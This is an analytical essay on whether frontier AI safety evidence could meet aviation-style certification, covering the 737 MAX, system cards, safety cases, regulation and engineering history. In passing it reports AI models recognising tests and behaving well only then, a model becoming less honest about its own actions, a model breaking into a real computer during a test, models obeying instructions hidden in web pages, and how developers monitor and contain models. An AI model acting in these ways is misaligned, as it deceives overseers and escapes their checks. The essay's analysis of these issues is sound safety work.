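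The FAA, which was supposed to catch such mistakes, also failed. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and the House committee judged its oversight grossly insufficient. Regulators need accurate information to judge an assurance case, but in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

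The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail further than the pilot can counteract with the control column.

The 2024 ban on single catastrophic failures would not by itself have stopped the original design, because Boeing had not classed the failure as catastrophic. The FAA's new guidance, which follows a 2020 instruction from Congress, addresses the mistake more directly. It emphasises that manufacturers should document how a system can fail and how quickly pilots would respond. They should also check that the crew will recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, using a simulator or flight tests in complex cases. But the FAA still does not think anyone can calculate the probability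 of a pilot's error, so this part of the case still rests on judgment.

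## How does the evidence offered for frontier AI compare with certification?

Frontier developers usually publish a system card with each new model. This is a long document that describes their tests and explains why they consider the release safe enough. An aircraft engineer would recognise parts of it, but developers have not fully completed any of the main steps towards an aircraft's certificate:

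| Step | What frontier developers have | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Policies that forbid some uses and leave the rest open | Partly met |
| Hazards | A short list of possible catastrophes, plus faults found in testing and use | Partly met |
| Safety requirements | Capability thresholds that call for safeguards, but no agreed limit on how often these may fail | Partly met |
| Specification | Documents on how a model should behave, but not on how it works | Mostly missing |
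| Verification | Large sets of tests, red-teaming and monitoring | Partly met |
| Independent approval | Outside testers whose consent the developer does not need | Missing |

As Bloomfield and Rushby argue, frontier AI systems have no fixed use, which hampers the early steps of certification, and no readable design, which hampers the later ones.

### A product without a fixed use

The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about where it will be used than an autopilot's designers do. Other companies build the model into products for hospitals, banks and schools, and members of the public use it with no training. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that those companies have to describe the environment and look for the hazards, and they ask which general claims about a model would help the companies most.

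Engine makers don't know every route an engine will fly, but they can state the temperatures and altitudes within which their safety figures hold. An AI developer could try to show that a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page on fewer than one in 10,000 pages. But that figure would depend on the pages tested, and anyone can write a new page designed to fool the model.

A developer can also plan for the worst case. Nuclear engineers do this with a "design basis", the most severe conditions a plant has to withstand. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies made safety commitments that take a similar approach, focusing on hostile users and catastrophic harm. Bloomfield and Rushby find this plausible, but complain that nobody explained the choice of hazards. Studies of AI in health care, law and education list quite different hazards.

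Developers add hazards to their lists after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company cites the episode as support for releasing models in stages. Learning from failures this way is sensible, but an aviation engineer has to look for such hazards before the product enters service.

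The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies impose real requirements. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company has to add safeguards. But the thresholds don't limit how often those safeguards may fail, whereas the FAA limits how often each class of failure may happen. Without such a limit, nobody can say whether a filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests is good enough.

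### A product without a readable design

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution come closest to a specification. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme they are nearer to system requirements, because they describe how a model should behave, not how it works. Aviation programmers can trace each requirement to particular code, but AI developers cannot trace "be honest" to particular weights or identify parts of the model that serve no requirement.

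Verification therefore depends mostly on testing from outside, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard. In 2025 they found no company or government framework that mentioned one. Companies relied on red-teaming and then fine-tuned the model to correct it, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

OpenAI has since moved towards their approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes several layers of protection. The company now aims to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models look for a way out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that classifiers examine a model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish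 within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Cutting off a model's internet access is a good safeguard because an engineer can check the connection without understanding the model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that reactor protection works similarly, by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling everything in the core. But customers want assistants that can browse the web and change files. As models gain that access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. Its simplest protection is therefore strongest before release, and afterwards it depends more on the model's good behaviour, which is much harder to verify.

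### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September, treats the model as having abilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, but not to new ones. Anthropic found only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold for new weapons. In hacking, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 in every test in the card, but Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack and found no critical way round its safeguards. Anthropic thinks the model is far from replacing the company's researchers, and judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low".

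Much of the evidence compares models with earlier ones. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5. When tested on independent work without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these results, but a comparison can't establish that either model is safe enough. If each of ten models gave harmless answers half a percentage point less often than the one before, the rate would fall by five points without any release looking much worse than the last. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by setting the acceptable result before the test.

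Anthropic's capability thresholds are fixed standards of that kind, but the company can change them. A model used to cross the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help people trying to make them. Now it must be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a weakening because a model has to be more capable to cross the threshold, and objects that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

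Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment exists, other measures are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The FAA attaches approximate numbers to such terms, but Anthropic states its overall verdict and main claims only in words.

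The phrases "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely" cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 6 in 10, which leaves a 4 in 10 chance of misalignment. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 50, the chance of uncontained misalignment is 1 in 125. If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 in 25,000.

Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, training processes designed to test its methods, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. If relying on each argument alone would wrongly clear one misaligned model in ten, and the arguments failed independently, requiring all four would wrongly clear only one in 10,000. But if a model's ability to recognise tests undermined all four, the figure could be close to one in ten, just as a shared fault can disable two backups. Anthropic lists as a limitation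 of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

An outside critic had raised similar doubts about Opus 4.8, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged "very low". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the reassurance sometimes went further than the evidence, though it does not claim that the model was unsafe. It questions whether the tests measured what they were supposed to, and whether models similar to the one being tested should act as judges. Anthropic had also written no new risk report for Opus 4.8, judging that it did not advance the frontier beyond an earlier model. Aircraft makers reuse old evidence too, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, but that plane's new engines show how a change to a familiar design can create a new hazard.

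Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026) worked unpaid, had access to the model for ten working days, and ran five tasks to help judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted its own summary, gave Anthropic the chance to edit it, and approved the final text. It did not try to verify that the model fell within Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment, so its work does not support the verdict of "low" risk from misalignment. The Risk Report includes Claude's review of the argument about misalignment.

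Anthropic's outside testers for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, also included Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That makes the testing more independent. But Anthropic doesn't need permission from any of its testers to release a model, while an aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission before an airliner carries passengers.

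### Safety cases for AI

A system card can report many tests without explaining why they show that the system is safe, whereas a safety case has to give that explanation. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In 2024, several groups proposed them for frontier AI, including Buhl, Sett and colleagues in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. In another paper that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for safety by what would prevent the harm.

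The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it cannot cause the harm in question. Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons is an example. This argument depends on tests that bring out everything the model can do, and it no longer holds once a model is capable enough to cause the harm.

A developer can then argue that safeguards would stop the harm even if the model or its user attempted it. This argument covers the whole product, so the same weights may be acceptable in one product and not in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of one model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and computer security.

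If the model is capable and the safeguards might fail, the developer has to argue that the model would not do the harm. This is the hardest claim to support, because one would also expect good behaviour in tests from a model that recognised them. Clymer and colleagues also considered relying on the judgment of trustworthy AI advisers, though a developer would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy. Anthropic's Risk Report uses all three main arguments: its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe, and severe misalignment is very unlikely.

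In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of such arguments. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but wanted an argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The Risk Report has some of that structure, but its main claims don't include such a limit.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, written by three specialists at the University of York, accepts that safety cases could help with frontier AI but objects to how AI researchers have used them. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and revise it until the product goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly proposed that developers write the case after training, to justify a release. The paper points out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because they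 don't crash in tests.

The paper also finds gaps in the reasoning. One proposed safety case gives no argument connecting its evidence to its claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. If the evidence is that the model failed every hacking test, the developer would still have to argue that the tests were hard enough, that the model was trying, and that better tools would not let it succeed. Without such reasoning, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly worries that writing safety cases could distort developers' thinking, and he thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

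In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

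Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety among these reviewers. The managers running the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

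This partly answers the York criticism, because a veto before training can change the product and not just its release date. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. Boeing's employees were in a similar position when they did certification work for the FAA.

### What the law requires

None of the main American or European laws on frontier AI requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before release. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the regulator a report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. They don't have to wait for approval, but the European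 Commission can later require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the Californian act and the EU code. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get round human oversight.

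Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor can establish that a company followed its procedures, but that alone doesn't show that the procedures are good enough. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

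Some proposals would come closer to certification. On 1 December, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, but it did not say how this would be enforced. The proposal would define these levels partly by perplexity, which is another way of expressing the pretraining loss. A loss of 1.94, for example, is a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It would also be a poor guide to danger by itself, because average loss reveals little about particular behaviour.

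Any such rule needs someone to judge the evidence. OpenAI wants international standards that define what counts as good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a frontier developer's plan for private assessors, who would have to start from scratch. It suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government body might be faster and more independent.

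### Air safety and the AI companies

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies also lack aviation's seriousness. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, a page of their book's online supplement, they quote the official report on an American airliner whose engine failed in 2018, killing a passenger. Investigators traced the failure to a fatigue crack in fan blade number 13, which had been through 32,636 cycles of use. They analysed the blade's metal and compared the blade with cracked ones from other engines of the same type. Such reports contain nearly 200 pages of detail, and American aviation has averaged about one fatal accident a year over two decades. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies treat the alignment of superintelligence as "a game", and offer loose ideas and reassurance rather than this kind of detailed analysis.

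They also cite NASA, which requires the chance of killing the crew to be no more than 1 in 270. They describe this as a limit per launch, but NASA applies it to a whole space station mission of up to 210 days. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Even the lower figure is 27 times NASA's limit, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider it far too optimistic.

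The two numbers are not really comparable. NASA's engineers calculate a risk for a particular spacecraft, while Amodei was guessing about a whole technology and did not offer his guess as an acceptable risk for a release. NASA's numbers have also been badly wrong. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster. But the engineers at least had something to dispute when a limit was stated, which they would not have with a verdict of "low".

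The companies can cite their response to the 2026 break-ins. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer, and Help Net Security reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had also become less honest with users about what it had done. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, though it does not attribute the decision to a particular incident. OpenAI complains that it bears such costs and delays without knowing whether its competitors take comparable precautions, and uses this as one argument for common standards.

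Both companies also published long accounts of what had gone wrong, which are more like accident reports than like the vague reassurance that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Lack of independence is still a weakness. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash, whereas Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for access.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better conduct is not enough, because nobody can build a superintelligence safely, however careful they are, while AIs are grown and humanity has only one real chance. Careful investigation does depend on there being a fault to find. The fan blade had a crack, but Anthropic found no single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

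## Is the comparison with bridges and aircraft fair?

Critics of the comparison object that bridges and aircraft became safe only after many of them had failed, so it is unfair to expect the same safety from a technology as young as frontier AI. The aviation industry, whose investigators traced an engine failure to one fan blade, is more than a century old.

### How many bridges fell?

Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue for quantitative guarantees. They write that about 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, which is a misreading of their source, and that a deeper theory of engineering then cut failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

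In a footnote to *The Great Bridge*, a history of the Brooklyn Bridge, David McCullough writes that about forty American bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built" (quoted in the blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870’s*, 2020). This ratio compares the number of bridges that fell with the number built, and it isn't the failure rate of new bridges because many of those that fell could have been older. The railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, which McCullough calls the worst case, was eleven years old when it collapsed under a train in December 1876.

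The ratio is hard to believe. If forty was a quarter of the total, Americans built only 160 bridges a year, or 1,600 in the decade. But Ohio alone had nearly 1,700 railway bridges and trestles in the early 1870s, according to *Engineering Success and Disaster* (Aldrich, 1999), a history of American railway bridges. By 1889, American railways had about 40,000 bridges longer than 20 feet.

Forty collapses a year is more plausible. George Vose, an engineer who campaigned for better inspection, gave the same number in *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887). But he was writing about the 1880s, when McCullough's count is only about twenty a year.

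Aldrich calculates that in 1888 and 1889, about one iron railway bridge in 4,445 failed each year, and one wooden bridge in 726. Over ten years, that is about 0.2 per cent of iron bridges and 1.4 per cent of wooden ones. These rates leave out road bridges, short bridges, trestles and many losses to fire and flood, so the full rate was higher, and it may have been higher still in the 1870s. Even so, they don't support a figure close to 25 per cent.

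The modern figure is sound. In a 2014 doctoral thesis at Utah State University, Wesley Cook estimated that about one American bridge in 4,700 collapses each year, or 0.2 per cent per decade. His figure covers more kinds of collapse than Aldrich's, so the two are not directly comparable. But bridges have clearly improved by much less than a fall from 25 to 0.4 per cent would suggest.

### What made bridges safer

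Better theory was only part of the reason. By the 1860s, a skilled engineer could calculate the force on each part of a bridge and make that part four or five times as strong as necessary. At Ashtabula, where 89 people died, investigators found that the top of the frame was only 1.6 times as strong as necessary. The engineer Theodore Cooper said that the failure "taught us nothing that we did not know before".

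Aldrich attributes most failures to choices that saved money, such as building in wood, leaving out a proper floor, or using light frames that a derailed train could knock down. In 1887, one such bridge collapsed after a locomotive hit a cow and threw her against the frame. Cooper and other leading engineers did not count knocked-down bridges as engineering failures, and blamed the railways' managers. Charles Stowell, New York State's bridge inspector, replied that a safe bridge has to withstand the accidents that trains actually have.

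AI companies have a similar choice when a model breaks into a real computer during a badly configured test. They can blame the set-up, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5, or they can ask why the model did so much harm when the set-up failed. The second approach, which was Stowell's, is better for the product's users because set-ups will go wrong again.

Bridge failures declined as railways replaced wood with metal, strengthened floors and inspected more carefully. Regulation also helped. In 1884, New York's railway commission required the drawings and force calculations for every railway bridge in the state, and hired Stowell to check them. Many companies strengthened their bridges before sending in the plans. Engineers also stopped testing new bridges by covering them with locomotives, because a bridge that passed might still collapse under one more pound, and the test could weaken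 the metal.

This history supports the demand for evidence outsiders can check, and suggests that such evidence can be useful long before a science is complete. But Stowell could compare each force with the strength of the iron, and software has no equivalent property to measure.

### Alchemy, telescopes and steam engines

In December 2017, AI researchers argued over how much theory they needed. Ali Rahimi of Google said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at a leading machine learning conference (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers relied on effective tricks they understood poorly.

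In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. For example, people had telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He compared using only well-understood methods to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

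In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that researchers could use to explain their insights to one another. He did not think the problem was a lack of theory, and he said mathematics for its own sake would not help. *Google AI Expert* reports some of his later proposals, such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. He thought AI had become too important to society for a slapdash approach.

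LeCun is right about how people invent things, but his examples are less helpful on safety. A telescope built without a theory of optics may give a blurred image, whereas a badly built boiler can kill everyone near it. Engineers could build steam engines without a theory of thermodynamics, and boilers kept exploding after physicists had worked one out. In 1865, an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* led to more than 1,100 deaths.

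Cryptography is a more worrying precedent. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares code-making before modern cryptographic theory to alchemy. A code can appear to work while an enemy reads every message, so its users may not learn from its failure until it is too late. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pose the same problem.

### Failures that people could survive

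Proponents of the argument from training can accept that bridges and aircraft matured through failure, but they reply that those failures were local and that enough people survived to learn from them. The collapse at Ashtabula destroyed one bridge, and railways across the country inspected theirs within weeks. In 1954, two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months of each other, killing 56 people. The authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it cracked from metal fatigue. Later designs used what the engineers learned.

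Most AI failures so far have also been survivable. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Hugging Face recovered from the break-in. Companies that learn from failures like these can reasonably say they are doing what bridge engineers did.

Two features of AI make the early history of engineering less reassuring. First, a company can give the same faulty model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, while a faulty bridge design spreads only as fast as people can build bridges. The company can usually withdraw the model just as quickly, but not if it has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama. Second, some of the feared failures, such as a pandemic or a permanent loss of control, would leave no opportunity to apply what we learned. This objection to the comparison is strongest for those failures and weak for minor ones, such as an assistant giving bad advice on spreadsheets.

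### Medicines without a known mechanism

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still do not know exactly how it works. If a regulator can approve a drug without this knowledge, a lack of understanding can't by itself rule out assurance that an AI system is safe.

Much of the confidence in a medicine comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or an alternative, such as a placebo. In a large trial, the groups are then alike apart from the treatment, so a clear difference in their health must be due to the drug, even if no one knows how it works. Before these trials, the company has to study the drug in the laboratory and in animals. After them, the regulator approves it for stated conditions and doses, and watches for harm once it is on sale.

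Such trials can miss rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, it could still affect as many as one patient in 1,000, according to the statistical rule of three. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after American regulators approved it, because a longer trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The results of a drug trial apply to later patients because human bodies are similar and the drug's chemistry is the same after the trial as during it. By contrast, a frontier developer may change its model every few months, people can use the model for almost anything, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

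For narrow uses of AI, though, the same kind of evidence is available. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using it found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. Nobody had to explain the network's weights to obtain this evidence. A developer could run similar trials of a frontier model for particular jobs, but a good result in breast screening would provide no assurance about the same model's advice on chemistry.

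### People whose brains nobody inspects

Governments license drivers and doctors without examining how their brains work. The British driving test lasts about 40 minutes. By the rule of three, 40 minutes without a crash rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only drivers who would crash more often than about once every 13 minutes. That would not justify letting a candidate onto a motorway if the test were the only evidence.

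The driving test works because examiners know a great deal about people. Someone who can park, read the road and give way at a junction can almost always do the same the next day, because human drivers learn and fail in familiar ways. Drivers also want to avoid injury, prison and higher insurance costs. When one driver has a bad idea, millions of others do not have it at the same moment. For more dangerous jobs, society adds checks, such as years of supervised practice for surgeons and a second pilot in an airliner.

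AI has some of these protections. Developers can supervise a model at work, limit what it can access and study its record. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model's behaviour comes largely from characters in human writing, some of our knowledge of people may apply to models too. But a model can write an excellent legal argument and then follow an instruction hidden in a web page, a combination few people would expect from a lawyer. Copies of a model share their weights, so a second copy is a much weaker check than a second pilot. Nobody knows how to make punishment matter to a model as prison matters to a driver, except by training the model again.

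### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. The taxis rely heavily on trained neural networks, so they are a test of whether a learned system's driving record can justify confidence in it.

Waymo's published figures to September 2025 cover about 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reports about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury. Its researchers take the human crash rates mainly from police reports and adjust them for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where the taxis drove. An earlier version of the analysis by Kusano and colleagues (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

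A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. The result is more convincing because both kinds of record support it, though Waymo took part in both analyses.

The comparison is limited because Waymo chooses the cities and conditions its taxis drive in, and they have driven mostly on city streets. They have also driven too few miles yet to compare death rates reliably. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two over 127 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Dalrymple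 and colleagues add that such evidence may go out of date, for example if human drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo could correct the software, and the authorities had a clear rule to judge it by.

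Driverless cars are still the best evidence that a learned system can earn assurance. But Waymo had advantages that frontier developers lack. It could count miles and crashes, compare them with human drivers' record, and expand one city at a time. A general-purpose assistant's use has no obvious unit equivalent to a mile, and much of the harm it does may never be reported to an insurer or the police.

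### Trained networks in aircraft

Aviation authorities have begun to allow trained networks under narrower conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation.

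EASA's approach replaces some of the usual evidence about code with what it calls learning assurance. An applicant must first define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the range of light, weather and runway types for a landing camera. The applicant must then show that the training data and separate test data both cover those conditions, and that the trained network still performs as required once installed on the aircraft's computer. This partly makes up for the missing link between requirements and code, because an inspector can trace a requirement to the data instead.

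The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for the same purpose, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. They limited its first edition to networks trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. EASA's 2024 guidance also excludes networks that keep learning in service, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use heavily.

Aviation does not reject a system merely because gradient descent produced it. Conventional assurance methods worked for the runway-sign network up to the middle criticality level. That network performed one task, and anyone could check its answers against the actual sign.

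Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain how a similar narrow job can have a precise safety requirement. Their example is a system that brakes a car in an emergency. Let S be the set of situations known to be safe, and let EB(S) be the situations that can result when the system acts in any of them. The requirement is then:

EB(S) ⊆ S

Emergency braking must never take the car out of the safe set S. This condition is easy to write down, but engineers still have to decide which situations belong in S, and the car has to detect them with imperfect sensors.

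Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering assumes a person who can take over, predictable behaviour, a well-defined setting and a complete specification. An automatic emergency brake already strains these assumptions, because it has to act faster than a driver can. They also distinguish the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of the technique used to perform it. A car in city traffic will meet situations that its designers never listed, whether they wrote the program by hand or trained it. Some of the difficulty of assuring AI therefore comes from the tasks people want it to do, and would remain even if people could read every line of the system.

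### A job that nobody can specify

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI safety researchers have been too quick to dismiss ordinary engineering. In 2021, he wrote on Twitter that adopting the safety practices common in other fields would be enough: "we'll get there". He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had ever made. The next year, he urged researchers to write a specification, even if it was "like pulling teeth". He pictured hundreds of pages listing specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for different uses.

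Steven Byrnes, who had earlier criticised Pope and Belrose's optimism about control, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of work people do.) Byrnes spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. He says they knew exactly what each part had to do. For example, a sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within a stated error and under stated conditions.

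He then asks what the specification would be for an AI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when its owners could not, so no one could list the right action for every situation in advance.

One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. A commenter on Byrnes's post, drawing on Nancy Leveson's work on industrial accidents, similarly suggests that engineers can specify the outcomes they don't want and the conditions that could lead to them, without describing everything the system does. Byrnes replies that a clever AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it obeyed only the letter of them. If it obeyed their spirit, he says, the single rule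 "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI would obey that rule either.

The second half of that reply goes too far for current models. Another commenter points out that AI companies' documents on model behaviour get longer as the models become more capable. A detailed rule on medical advice gives trainers and testers something definite to check, unlike "Don't do bad things". Byrnes has a stronger case about the guarantee, since no such document provides one.

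Byrnes accepts that developers could make a language model 99.99 per cent reliable at a specific task. But he warns that distribution shift could make it unreliable, just as a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track might fail in cold rain.

Still, Byrnes does not want to abandon high-reliability engineering. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the Sun's atmosphere, and his colleagues succeeded because they understood it well enough to predict its behaviour there. He thinks advanced AIs will likewise have to behave well the first time they have a real opportunity to take power permanently, with "no do-overs". The specification would probably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and he admits he does not know how to write or verify such a specification.

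Achiam and Byrnes therefore disagree most about whether that moment will come. If AI improves gradually and people can correct each failure, the ordinary cycle of specifying, testing and repairing may be enough. Byrnes denies that gradual progress would help. If someone fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not show that the full-sized one is safe.

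Byrnes's example is based on real events. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists in the American bomb programme considered whether the explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the air. They could not find out by experiment, so they calculated the energy such a reaction would produce and lose, and found that it would lose energy faster than it produced it. They had equations for a situation that nobody had ever observed, which is what he thinks AI developers will need.

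## Does a lack of assurance make a system unsafe?

Unlike the physicists of 1945, AI developers cannot calculate what would happen in a situation nobody has observed, but that does not by itself make their models dangerous. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod in a car. If the rod meets a safety standard, the car would be exactly as safe with the same rod in a world without that standard. The commenter would still think it foolish to use the rod without a standard.

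The argument from training ends by moving from "nobody has shown that this model is safe" to "this model is unsafe". This step is invalid as a claim about probability, because a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone can prove anything about it. But it can be sound as a rule about who must prove what before people use the model.

### When missing proof is evidence

A missing proof is sometimes a reason to suspect danger. Suppose engineers produce 100 designs, of which 50 are safe, and they can prove the safety of 45 of those. Of the 55 designs without a proof, 5 are safe, so a design without a proof has a 9 per cent chance of being safe. But if engineers have no way to prove any design safe, all 100 lack a proof, and the chance is still 50 per cent.

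An airliner that fails to get a certificate is suspicious because sound airliners usually get one. No frontier model has comparable assurance, so the lack of it is hardly evidence that any particular model is unsafe.

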